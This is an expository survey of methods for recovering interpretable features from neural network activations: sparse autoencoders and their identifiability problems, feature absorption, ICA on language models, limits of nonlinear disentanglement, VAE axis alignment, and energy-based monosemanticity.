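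A hard limit can also break the symmetry. If only one unit may be active, the rotated code for water loses one of its two entries, and the reconstruction misses half of the activation's squared length. But a limit of two excludes nothing, so every rotation is as good as before. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show a similar failure with four known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet the encoder's directions did not line up with the features, and the decoder's directions had rotated to compensate. They prove that when an SAE has more units than there are features, many solutions have zero reconstruction error, some of which recover no true feature.

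### Recovering more features than dimensions

When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, some combinations of directions add up to zero, as red, green and blue did in the earlier example. Different codes can therefore give the same activation. Sparsity removes this ambiguity if every combination that adds up to zero involves many directions, because two codes that each use only a few directions cannot differ by such a combination.

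The restricted isometry property, from the field of compressed sensing, makes this precise. A dictionary has the property for s units if every code z with at most s non-zero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1. In plain terms, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sparse code, which requires any s of its directions to be close to perpendicular when δ is small. Now suppose that two codes with k active units each produce the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D turns it into zero. If the property holds for 2k units, only the zero code can produce zero, so the two codes must be identical.

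The three colours in a plane show how strict this condition is. Any two of red, green and blue satisfy the inequality with δ = ½, so a code with one active colour is unique. If amounts can be negative, a code with two active colours is not unique, because minus one third of green plus minus one third of blue gives the same point as dark red. The earlier conclusion that the point must be dark red therefore relied on non-negative amounts as well as sparsity.

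Nobody can check the property directly for a dictionary of realistic size. With 4,096 units and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ combinations to test.

### One dictionary, two codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that learning the same dictionary every time does not guarantee the same codes. Their counterexample contains a plane with four directions, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). An SAE with two active units can reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly from the first pair of directions, each with strength 1, or from the second pair, each with strength about 0.75. A TopK objective scores the two codes equally, although they share no active units. An L1 penalty would favor the second pair in this case, because its strengths sum to 1.49 rather than 2. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist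 but does not show that SAEs often learn them.

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the units. They prove that this holds under four conditions:

- Both SAEs rebuild almost every activation with little error.
- The isometry inequality holds for the units active on any two inputs that actually occur, taken together. This is weaker than the full property, and a sample of data is enough to estimate it.
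- Units appear in varied combinations, so that no two are always active together.
- For each combination of active units, their strengths vary freely enough to reveal the separate directions.

The third condition reflects a general limit. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the fourth condition after they formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their original version was too weak.

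The theorem concerns agreement between runs, so two SAEs could satisfy it and both be wrong about the network's features. Its conditions may also be hard to meet. Barez and colleagues think strongly overlapping directions are probably unavoidable in large language models. They describe getting around this by fine-tuning the language model together with an SAE whose dictionary directions must be close to perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, but they are features of the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

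Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the TopK SAE. The first lets units take negative values and keeps the k largest in absolute size, because an SAE with only positive values often uses two units for a direction and its opposite. The second penalises overlap among the 2k units with the largest values for each input, which are the most likely to compete. The third is a multistep encoder that revises its code five times rather than computing it once, since finding the best sparse code is hard even with a known dictionary. On synthetic data, the three changes together made separate runs agree almost perfectly. On real activations, the multistep encoder improved reconstruction but lowered agreement about which units were active. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly in optimisation.

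### Where training can get stuck

Tang and colleagues give a simple case of such a problem. Two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together, and the SAE has two units. The first unit responds to both features with strength 1 and has the decoder direction (½, ½). The second never responds. The output is (½, ½) for either feature, and the squared errors add up to 1. Using both units would reduce the error to zero, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it, and the dead unit receives no gradient that could bring it back.

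The total error would also be 1 if the first unit responded to only one feature, so this is an example of monosemantic and polysemantic solutions having the same squared error. Tang and colleagues prove that similar traps exist for every division of the features among units that the encoder can produce and in which some unit responds to several features. They call these traps partial minima because each is optimal for the encoder with the decoder fixed and for the decoder with the encoder fixed. Training does not necessarily stop at a partial minimum, because changing the encoder and decoder together may still reduce the error.

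Their theory also assumes that two features are almost never present at once. Their own benchmark doesn't fit this assumption, since about ten of its 1,000 features are present at a time. On that benchmark, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9 per cent of the features almost exactly, while a ReLU SAE recovered none to the same standard. This suggests that how an SAE enforces sparsity can matter as much as whether it does.

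Tang and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to restart dead units in directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly, which lowered the final loss for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The other, feature anchoring, holds some units close to feature directions that must be known in advance. It raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6 per cent.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a concept that has one unit in a small SAE has several narrower units in a larger one. For example, a unit for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, may be replaced by separate units for digits and letters in base64. Splitting can be useful, as when a unit for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks. In feature absorption, a general unit fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. For example, a unit for words that start with S may not activate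 on "short" because another unit does instead. Absorption makes a unit an unreliable detector even if everything that activates it fits a single description.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both absorption and splitting from the L1 objective. Suppose a network represents every dog with one direction at strength 1, and adds a perpendicular direction, also at strength 1, if the dog is a labrador. An SAE with a "dog" unit and a "labrador" unit along these directions incurs an L1 penalty of 2 for each labrador. A single unit along the diagonal between them reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41. The loss is therefore lower with absorption, where the "dog" unit is inactive for labradors even though the network uses its "dog" direction for all dogs. If every other breed also has its own unit, the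 "dog" unit never activates, and the result is splitting.

Dorrell's general result is that in an optimal dictionary, no unit is active only when another unit is active, unless the two have the same direction. This rules out strict hierarchies, such as a labrador unit that is active only when a dog unit is. Dorrell tested a version of this condition on about 14 million pairs of units in an SAE trained on GPT-2, and no pair violated it on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs violated it on French text, German text and computer code, so the condition is not trivially true. A lack of hierarchies in an SAE is therefore no evidence that the network lacks them.

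This seems to conflict with the chain of units for food, potatoes and hash browns that Peng and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if the narrower units are sometimes active without the broader ones, as absorption would cause, or if those SAEs had not reached an optimum of the L1 objective.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption as a partial minimum where training can get stuck. If that were the whole explanation, better optimisation would solve the problem. On Dorrell's account, better optimisation would make absorption more complete, and only a different objective would help. The labrador example supports Dorrell, because the absorbed solution has a lower loss. TopK also favours absorption, because replacing two active units with one frees a place for another.

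Under the L1 objective, any activation that uses two units could be rebuilt with a smaller penalty by one unit pointing straight at it, so an SAE of unlimited width has an optimal solution with a separate unit for every data point. Fewer units are enough if several points lie along the same ray from the decoder's constant c, or so close to c that activating a unit would add more penalty than it saves in reconstruction error. The limit on the number of units is therefore largely what stops an SAE from memorising its data, and a sparsity penalty alone does not determine how broad a concept should be.

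An SAE can also split a feature that is active on most inputs into two units. Dorrell shows that in one dimension, with a weak penalty, a variable that is non-zero less than half the time gets one unit, while a more active one gets two units pointing in opposite directions. Such pairs appear in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2, and they disappear if units can take negative values. The split is a by-product of the SAE, so someone who reads the two units as separate concepts would be misinterpreting them.

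These results describe ideal solutions to the L1 problem when the encoder is unrestricted. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and Dorrell checked them only for pairs and samples of units.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Each unit adds its own direction to the reconstruction, at a strength of zero or more. This can represent a feature such as "this image shows water", which can be weaker or stronger, but not a concept with an internal layout, such as the day of the week.

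*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also presents evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for sums that wrap around, like counting forward from Saturday into the next week. An SAE needs more than one unit to represent a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, it could use four units that point east, north, west and south, with an average L1 penalty of 1.27 per day. Using seven units, one for each day, lowers the penalty to 1. The sparsity constraint therefore favours seven units, each of which looks perfectly monosemantic. The order of the days is then recorded only in the dictionary, where the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

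Whether this loses anything depends on how the network uses the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the view that the weekday circle is continuous. It finds that a language model's sensitivity to small perturbations has seven minima around the circle, each centred on a weekday. Steering the activations along the circle had almost no effect on the model's predicted hour, while steering in another direction shifted it by one to two hours. If the days are seven separate states, seven units may describe them well.

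The evidence for continuous structure is stronger for other concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds (smooth, low-dimensional curves and surfaces) for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations from one point to another along a manifold, the model's outputs changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the positions in between.

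### Patches and blocks

A linear decoder can still approximate a curved structure, as short straight lines can approximate a circle, with each unit covering a small region. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a way to rebuild activations, and Nelson and colleagues' theorem implies that under their conditions the regions are nearly identifiable. But each unit then represents only a piece of a concept. Bhalla and colleagues point out that activating one unit may push the network's activation off the curve instead of along it, which could explain why steering with single SAE units often works poorly.

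A more compact solution is possible in principle. If a structure lies in an m-dimensional space, m units can span that space and all be active for every point. Bhalla and colleagues prove that ideal sparse coding finds this solution if such a group of units exists, reconstruction is accurate, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2m − 1). For a circle, where m = 2, the limit is one third, so a dictionary with seven neighbouring weekday directions does not meet the condition. An ordinary SAE is also limited to non-negative activations, so two units cover only the wedge between their directions, and a full circle around the origin needs at least three.

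Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, and none found the compact solution. Reconstruction kept improving long after the number of units had passed the dimension of the structure. The SAEs also didn't divide the structures into neat patches. For calendar years, some units responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Grouping units that tend to be active together recovered structures for temperature, colour and political bias, but the researchers consider this workaround unreliable.

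The sparsity constraint can also apply to blocks of units. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into blocks of, for example, three units, treats each block's values as a vector, and keeps only the k blocks with the longest vectors. The vector's length shows how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows which version of the concept it is. Rotating the units within a block changes neither the block's length nor the reconstruction, so each block keeps the rotation symmetry that sparsity on single units removes. A single unit therefore has no meaning of its own, and only the block can be called monosemantic.

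On synthetic data made of known lines and curved structures, the blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each structure's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for single units of a TopK SAE. In the image model DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average. Blocks also take fewer bits to identify, since specifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while specifying 30 active units out of 3,000 takes about 239. In InceptionV1, where different neurons detect curves at different angles, one block was active for curves at every angle, and the position within the block gave the angle.

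*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) observes that even when a concept has enough room, training may not put all of it there. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found that some structures still split across two blocks when there were exactly as many blocks as features. They reduced the problem with a selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered structures from 77 to 90 per cent. Mixing blocks of different sizes failed under all four selection rules they tried, so a researcher must still choose a single block size for all concepts. In DINOv3 and CLIP, most features remained spread over several blocks, and they had to disable quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

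## Statistical independence instead of sparsity

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals by assuming that the original signals are statistically independent. If the features in a layer are independent and combine linearly, ICA can find their directions without a sparsity penalty. But standard ICA returns at most as many components as the layer has dimensions, so it can undo a rotation of the features but can't recover all of them when they are in superposition.

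### Separating mixed signals

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with the example of two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. If s stands for the voices and x for the recordings, then x = As, where the matrix A holds the unknown weights. The task is to recover s from x alone. Finding features in a layer's activations is the same problem, with features in place of voices and neurons in place of microphones.

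ICA has three steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean of each coordinate.
2. Whiten the data, which means applying a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1.
3. Search for the rotation that makes the distribution of each coordinate as far from Gaussian (the bell curve) as possible.

Whitening undoes any stretching and skewing by A, so only a rotation remains unknown. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) points out that correlations can't determine this rotation, because every rotation of whitened data is also white. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose two variables take the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

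The third step relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. A coordinate that mixes two features should therefore look more Gaussian than one that carries a single feature. A common measure of the difference is kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3:

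kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

Kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian. It is positive for heavy-tailed variables, which are usually near zero and occasionally very large, and negative for flat ones, such as a variable that takes every value in a range equally often. If two independent features both have kurtosis κ, a coordinate at an angle θ to one of them has kurtosis

κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The coordinate's kurtosis is furthest from zero when the coordinate lines up with a feature, and half as large at 45 degrees. If both features are Gaussian, κ is zero and so is the kurtosis at every angle. No other measure could identify the features either, because the joint distribution of two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance is the same in every direction. ICA therefore works with at most one Gaussian feature. When it succeeds, it recovers the features up to their order, scale and sign.

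### Whether sparsity comes back

The theory of ICA does not require sparse features. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate it with two variables that are uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, so neither is near zero most of the time. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point along the columns of A.

The earlier example of water and grass shows where ICA and an L1 penalty differ. Suppose water and grass are each either present or absent, are equally common, and occur independently.

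| Share of images with each concept | Kurtosis, original axes | Kurtosis, axes rotated by 45° | Axes with the lower L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.1 | 7.5 | original |
| 50% | −2.0 | −1.0 | original |
| 70% | −1.2 | −0.6 | rotated |
| 95% | 15.1 | 7.5 | rotated |

An ICA algorithm that maximises the absolute value of kurtosis recovers the original axes in all four cases, while minimising the L1 penalty gives the wrong axes when the concepts are common. Kurtosis is the same for features active 5 and 95 per cent of the time because centring makes a rare absence equivalent to a rare presence. However, kurtosis can't distinguish an on-off feature from a Gaussian when the feature is active about 21 or 79 per cent of the time, because its kurtosis is then zero.

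In practice, the choice of objective often reintroduces sparsity. According to Hyvärinen, scoring each component's value u by −log cosh(u), a smoothed version of −|u|, works well in many applications. Maximising −|u| is the same as minimising the L1 norm of the centred and whitened code. This suits heavy-tailed features but not flat ones. If water and grass each appear independently in half of all images, every whitened activation is 1 or −1, so the average absolute value is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, each activation is 0 half the time and ±1.41 otherwise, so the average absolute value falls to 0.71. An algorithm that maximises this score would therefore choose the rotated axes, which mix water and grass.

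ICA does not require sparsity in principle, but a common version of it favors sparse activity. This bias is weaker than the sparsity constraint in an SAE because nothing sets a component to exactly zero.

### ICA on language models

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs with ICA and principal component analysis (PCA) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and judged the SAE features more interpretable. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that this comparison underrated ICA by using a standard implementation that works poorly on language-model activations.

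Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations for each layer of the residual stream and, separately, each model's word embeddings. They used FastICA, an algorithm that revises the rotation repeatedly until the components stop changing, and made three adjustments:

- They scaled every activation to length 1 before centring, because a few tokens have enormous activations that can dominate the fit.
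- They accepted a layer once 95 per cent of its components had settled, instead of waiting for the slowest, and flagged the rest as unstable.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

The first two adjustments raised the number of GPT-2 layers with an acceptable fit from 2 to 10 out of 12, and reduced the number of iterations by 21.5 per cent.

In all three models, the resulting components had higher kurtosis than SAE directions, which had higher kurtosis than random ones. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its higher kurtosis isn't evidence that its features are better than those of SAEs. The difference between SAE and random directions is more informative, because the SAE training objective doesn't include kurtosis.

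Liu and Han then drew 50 components at random from each model and had expert annotators describe what each responded to. Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested each high-confidence label on new prompts that should or shouldn't activate the component, and found full support for 121 labels and partial support for 6. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

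These figures show that people can describe most ICA components, but the annotators didn't audit SAE units or random directions the same way, so the figures don't show whether ICA does better than other methods. Each label also covers only one side of the component, positive or negative, whichever had the strongest example. The two sides can respond to different things, which would make the component as a whole polysemantic. Liu and Han avoid this in their benchmarks by treating the two sides as separate non-negative units.

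The audited components also showed emergent sparsity, although the choice of objective may have encouraged it. Of the 150 components, 149 had positive kurtosis, often very high. A component for arrests and convictions had a kurtosis of 46, as high as that of an on-off feature present in 2 per cent of tokens. Six of the eight components without a usable label had a kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with four of the 142 with one. The components people could interpret were therefore mostly those with rare, strong activity.

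High kurtosis may also just make a component easier to label. Liu and Han measured how many tokens of preceding text each component needed to respond, and found that components with higher kurtosis needed fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component that depends on a whole paragraph is harder to describe than one whose top examples all show the same trigger word, even if it represents one concept.

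### How the components compare with SAE units

Two benchmark tests compare the methods more directly. The first measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as world news, from only a few components or units. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA, which suggests that non-Gaussian directions are more useful here than directions of high variance. In Gemma, SAEs with smaller dictionaries did worse than ICA, so dictionary size does not explain ICA's performance.

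The second test switches off the components most associated with a concept and checks whether classifiers for that concept get worse by more than classifiers for other concepts. ICA did better than SAEs when a small or moderate number of components were switched off, but SAEs matched and sometimes beat it at larger numbers. Liu and Han warn against reading too much into this test alone, because its results can depend heavily on the settings.

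The two methods find related but different directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE unit in the same layer with the most similar direction. Among the audited components, the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, and individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, a single ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas SAE units mostly peaked at one token or a short span. The SAE units may be more precise, or they may split one financial context among several units. It's impossible to tell which from this comparison, because nobody knows the model's true features.

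### Fewer components than features

ICA's main limitation is that it can't return more components than a layer has dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B that limit is 2,304, while one of the SAEs in the comparison has about 16,000 units. If the model stores more features than dimensions, ICA must mix several features into one component or miss some features altogether. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer rather than a replacement for SAEs.

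Hyvärinen notes that the theory can be extended beyond equal numbers of signals and measurements. Overcomplete ICA, which looks for more components than dimensions, has to find the feature directions and also work out how strongly each feature is present in a given input. Non-Gaussian statistics still provide evidence about the directions, but independence alone can't determine the strengths. In the earlier colour example, the directions were known, but telling dark red from salmon pink still took a further assumption, such as sparsity. Liu and Han leave overcomplete ICA to future work, so their results don't show how well it would work on a language model.

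ICA also has difficulty with correlated features, and many concepts are correlated. According to Hyvärinen, ICA often gives good results even when the components are far from independent, but after whitening, its rotation keeps them exactly uncorrelated. Every labrador is a dog, so perfect "dog" and "labrador" detectors would be positively correlated, and ICA could not return both.

### When features combine non-linearly

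The guarantees for ICA also depend on linear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence does not in general identify the original signals if the mixing can be non-linear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) recount this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and prove a related one for disentanglement, the aim of having each unit of a representation track one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour or position.

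Their proof starts from any set of independent, continuous factors and builds a new set in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every coordinate mixes all the factors.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

The rotation does not change the joint distribution of independent standard Gaussians, so the new factors are independent and have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. But each new factor depends on all the old ones. For example, with two uniform factors and a 45-degree rotation, raising the first old factor from 0.5 to 0.9 while keeping the second at 0.5 raises both new factors from 0.5 to 0.82.

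A sufficiently flexible decoder can undo the change and produce the same images from either set, so it is impossible to tell from the images which set is the real one. Linear ICA avoids this problem because a linear decoder cannot carry out the first two steps. Without that restriction, any continuous distribution can cause the ambiguity that only Gaussians cause in the linear case.

The theorem rules out a method that recovers the true factors from observations alone for all data and models, but a suitable model may still succeed on particular data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovery requires assumptions about the model that narrow down the possible solutions, and assumptions about the data that make the remaining solution the right one. Examples of such assumptions are sparsity, linear mixing, and the requirement in non-negative factorisation that activity cannot fall below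 zero.

Additional information about the data can also help. Locatello and colleagues suggest using the order of frames in a video, or groups of inputs known to share a factor. Contrastive learning uses similar information when it trains on related pairs. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, point to identifiability results that use interventional data, which show what happens when someone deliberately changes a factor.

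### Why variational autoencoders align with axes

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) often scored highest in tests of disentanglement, although they were not designed to align concepts with units. For each input, a VAE's encoder gives every unit a mean and a variance, and the decoder receives a random sample from the Gaussian they define. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as these Gaussians move away from a standard Gaussian. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a constant β.

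Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to a computational shortcut. The general VAE objective has the same rotation symmetry as plain reconstruction, but in practice VAEs use independent noise for each unit, which breaks the symmetry.

To see how, take a linear decoder with two units whose directions are m₁ and m₂. If the noise in the units has variances σ₁² and σ₂², the expected reconstruction error that it causes is

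‖m₁‖²σ₁² + ‖m₂‖²σ₂²

The penalty rises as the noise falls, and for a fixed penalty the product σ₁σ₂ is fixed. The error is then smallest when the unit with more influence on the output gets less noise, and this minimum error is proportional to ‖m₁‖‖m₂‖. Rotating the code changes the lengths of m₁ and m₂ but not the area of the parallelogram they span, so the product of the lengths is smallest when m₁ and m₂ are perpendicular.

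Rolínek and colleagues give an example with m₁ = (4, −3, 5) and m₂ = (1, 1, −1). With the original directions, the minimum error is 24.5 in suitable units, and rotating the code by 45 degrees raises it to 52.4. Because the original directions are not quite perpendicular, a rotation of about 5 degrees gives the lowest error, 23.2. If the original units stood for two real concepts, the VAE would therefore be slightly misaligned with them.

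The mechanism selects axes by how strongly they affect the output, as PCA does, rather than by their independence. If water and grass had perpendicular directions of equal length, every rotation of the axes would give the same error, so training the VAE would not favor the monosemantic one.

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained β-VAEs that allowed correlated noise, along with plain autoencoders. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning better disentanglement. The dSprites dataset consists of simple shapes that vary in properties such as size and position.

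| Data | β-VAE, separate noise | β-VAE, correlated noise | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Allowing correlated noise removed the advantage on all three datasets, which is good evidence for the explanation and also evidence that a network can align units with concepts without sparse activity. Some units in a trained VAE carry only noise, which the decoder ignores, but this is true of those units for every input, and nothing pushes the remaining units towards zero. Still, a score of 0.33 on simple shapes is far from one concept per unit.

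Several later methods add an explicit penalty on dependence between units. Locatello and colleagues compared six VAE-based methods on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each, for a total of more than 12,000 models. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random seed. The penalties generally made the noisy samples less correlated, as intended. But for most methods, the means, which researchers normally use as the representation, became more correlated as the penalty increased.

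Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. Reconstruction error and the other label-free scores they tried were poor guides. Settings that had done well on one dataset and metric beat or matched a randomly chosen model only 54.9 per cent of the time on another dataset with another metric. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports that the metrics do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

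## Non-negative activity with an energy cost

A neuron whose activity cannot be negative needs a baseline level to represent a quantity that goes down as well as up. Baseline activity uses energy, and a neuron that mixes two quantities usually needs more of it. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, under certain conditions, penalizing this extra energy use is enough to give every neuron a single meaning, with no sparsity penalty. They took both constraints from biology, where neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy.

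The theory is about factors such as an object's size or position. The energy of a code is the average squared activity of each neuron, summed over all neurons.

### Why a mixed neuron costs more

Suppose two factors, e₁ and e₂, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position in an image, vary independently and take every value between −1 and 1 equally often. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the factors and adds a constant, its bias, just large enough to keep the activity from going below zero. A neuron for e₁ alone needs a bias of 1, because e₁ can be as low as −1. A neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a bias of 1.4, because independent factors will sometimes reach e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1 together.

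A neuron's average squared activity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. Both factors average zero here, so the mean is simply the bias. Rotating the code leaves the total variance unchanged but raises the biases:

| The two neurons | Bias of each | Energy from variance | Energy from biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ | 1.4 | 0.67 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
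| rotated by 45 degrees | 1.41 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 4.67 |

The energy cost therefore breaks the rotation symmetry, and it favours the monosemantic axes.

The general proof uses the same comparison. If neuron j gives factor k the weight Mⱼₖ, and every factor ranges from −a to a, the neuron needs a bias of a(|Mⱼ₁| + |Mⱼ₂| + …). Squaring this bias produces one term for each weight and a cross term, 2a²|Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|, for each pair of weights. The theorem fixes the variance of the whole layer so that the network cannot save energy by going silent, and this keeps the sum of the single-weight terms constant. Only the cross terms can change, and they all disappear only when each neuron has at most one non-zero weight.

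The theorem guarantees that each neuron represents only one factor, but it does not limit how many neurons can represent the same factor. For example, four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity, use exactly as much energy as the original.

These neurons are monosemantic but not sparse. The neuron for e₁ has activity e₁ + 1, which takes every value between 0 and 2 equally often and is almost never zero.

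### What the correction adds

A real network does not receive the factors directly, so Whittington and colleagues prove a second theorem for a network that receives only a linear mixture of them, x = De, and must rebuild x exactly from its activity z with a linear decoder, x = Wz + c. In the codes with the least energy, each neuron again encodes at most one factor, and every factor has at least one neuron. The proof requires the columns of D to be perpendicular and equally long, which is approximately true of a random mixture with many more measurements than factors. For other mixtures, Whittington and colleagues argue intuitively that separate neurons are often favoured, but they do not prove it.

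Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published proof, and the corrected version adds two assumptions. One is that the decoder's squared weights add up to a fixed number; the original only required them to be finite. Without this constraint, the network could keep halving its activity and doubling its decoder weights, so no code would have the least energy.

The other new assumption is that activity must be a linear function of the factors. Without it the theorem is false, as a counterexample with two factors and four neurons shows. Instead of representing a quantity u with one neuron and a bias, the network can use two neurons, one equal to u when u is positive and the other equal to −u when u is negative. Each is zero otherwise, so neither needs a bias, and the decoder recovers u by subtraction. Whittington and colleagues apply this to the mixed quantities (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2.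 The resulting code has an energy of 0.67, compared with 1.33 for the best linear code with the same total decoder weight. All four neurons respond to both factors, and no non-negative code with that decoder weight uses less energy.

The energy of this code is the average of u² + v², where u and v are the two quantities, and rotation does not change that average. Splitting e₁ and e₂ into positive and negative parts would also give an energy of 0.67. Once a network can split quantities like this, the rotation symmetry returns and the energy cost no longer distinguishes monosemantic axes from mixed ones. Sparsity also emerges from the split, because half of the neurons have zero activity for any input.

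A ReLU layer can compute such a split, so the theorems do not guarantee monosemantic neurons in ReLU networks. The evidence for monosemantic neurons in these networks comes from experiments.

### The mutual information ratio and the experiments

Whittington and colleagues trained networks with three penalties added to the usual loss: on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. Some networks used ReLU instead of the penalty on negative activity. Like the fixed decoder in the theorem, the weight penalty stops the network from shrinking its activity and compensating with larger weights.

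They scored the results with the mutual information ratio (MIR). The mutual information Iₙf measures how much the activity of neuron n reveals about factor f. Each neuron's preference for its favourite factor is

rₙ = (largest Iₙf) / (sum of Iₙf over all factors)

If r is the average preference of the active neurons and F is the number of factors, then

MIR = (r − 1/F) / (1 − 1/F)

The MIR score is 1 if every active neuron is informative about a single factor, and 0 if every neuron is equally informative about all factors. With six factors, a layer in which each neuron is equally informative about two of them would score 0.4. Unlike the more common mutual information gap, MIR does not penalise a layer for having several neurons per factor.

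The simplest test used a linear network with one hidden layer of 188 neurons. The network received rotated mixtures of six independent factors and was trained to predict another linear mixture of those factors. With all three penalties, the hidden layer divided into groups of neurons, one for each factor. With no penalties, or with any one of the three left out, individual neurons responded to several factors. Autoencoders gave the same result, including deep ones trained on non-linear mixtures.

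In a network with five hidden ReLU layers, every layer separated the factors. When Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later ones separated them. They suggest that a layer can separate the factors only after earlier layers have undone the non-linearity. These hidden layers had at least 180 neurons for six factors, more than enough for the mixed split code in the counterexample. The theorems do not explain why training did not produce that code.

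The constraints also helped on images from Shapes3D, a set of synthetic scenes with six known factors, where adding a ReLU to a β-VAE raised its mutual information gap. VAEs with a ReLU and a weight penalty were competitive with methods that explicitly penalise dependence between units.

ReLU also sets many activations to zero, so Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparsity was the real cause. They trained the one-layer network with sparsity penalties of various strengths. None of these penalties separated the factors, and neither did a sparsity penalty on the weights.

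For example, if the activity encoding the two uniform factors can be negative and needs no bias, the average L1 norm is 1.00 for the aligned code and 0.94 for the code rotated by 45 degrees. Minimizing an L1 penalty therefore selects the most thoroughly mixed axes. The same failure occurs in the earlier example where water and grass appear in most images.

### Whether factors reach their extremes together

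Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that a weaker assumption than independence is enough. A neuron's bias depends only on the lowest value that its weighted sum reaches, so it matters which extreme combinations of the factors occur, not how often they occur.

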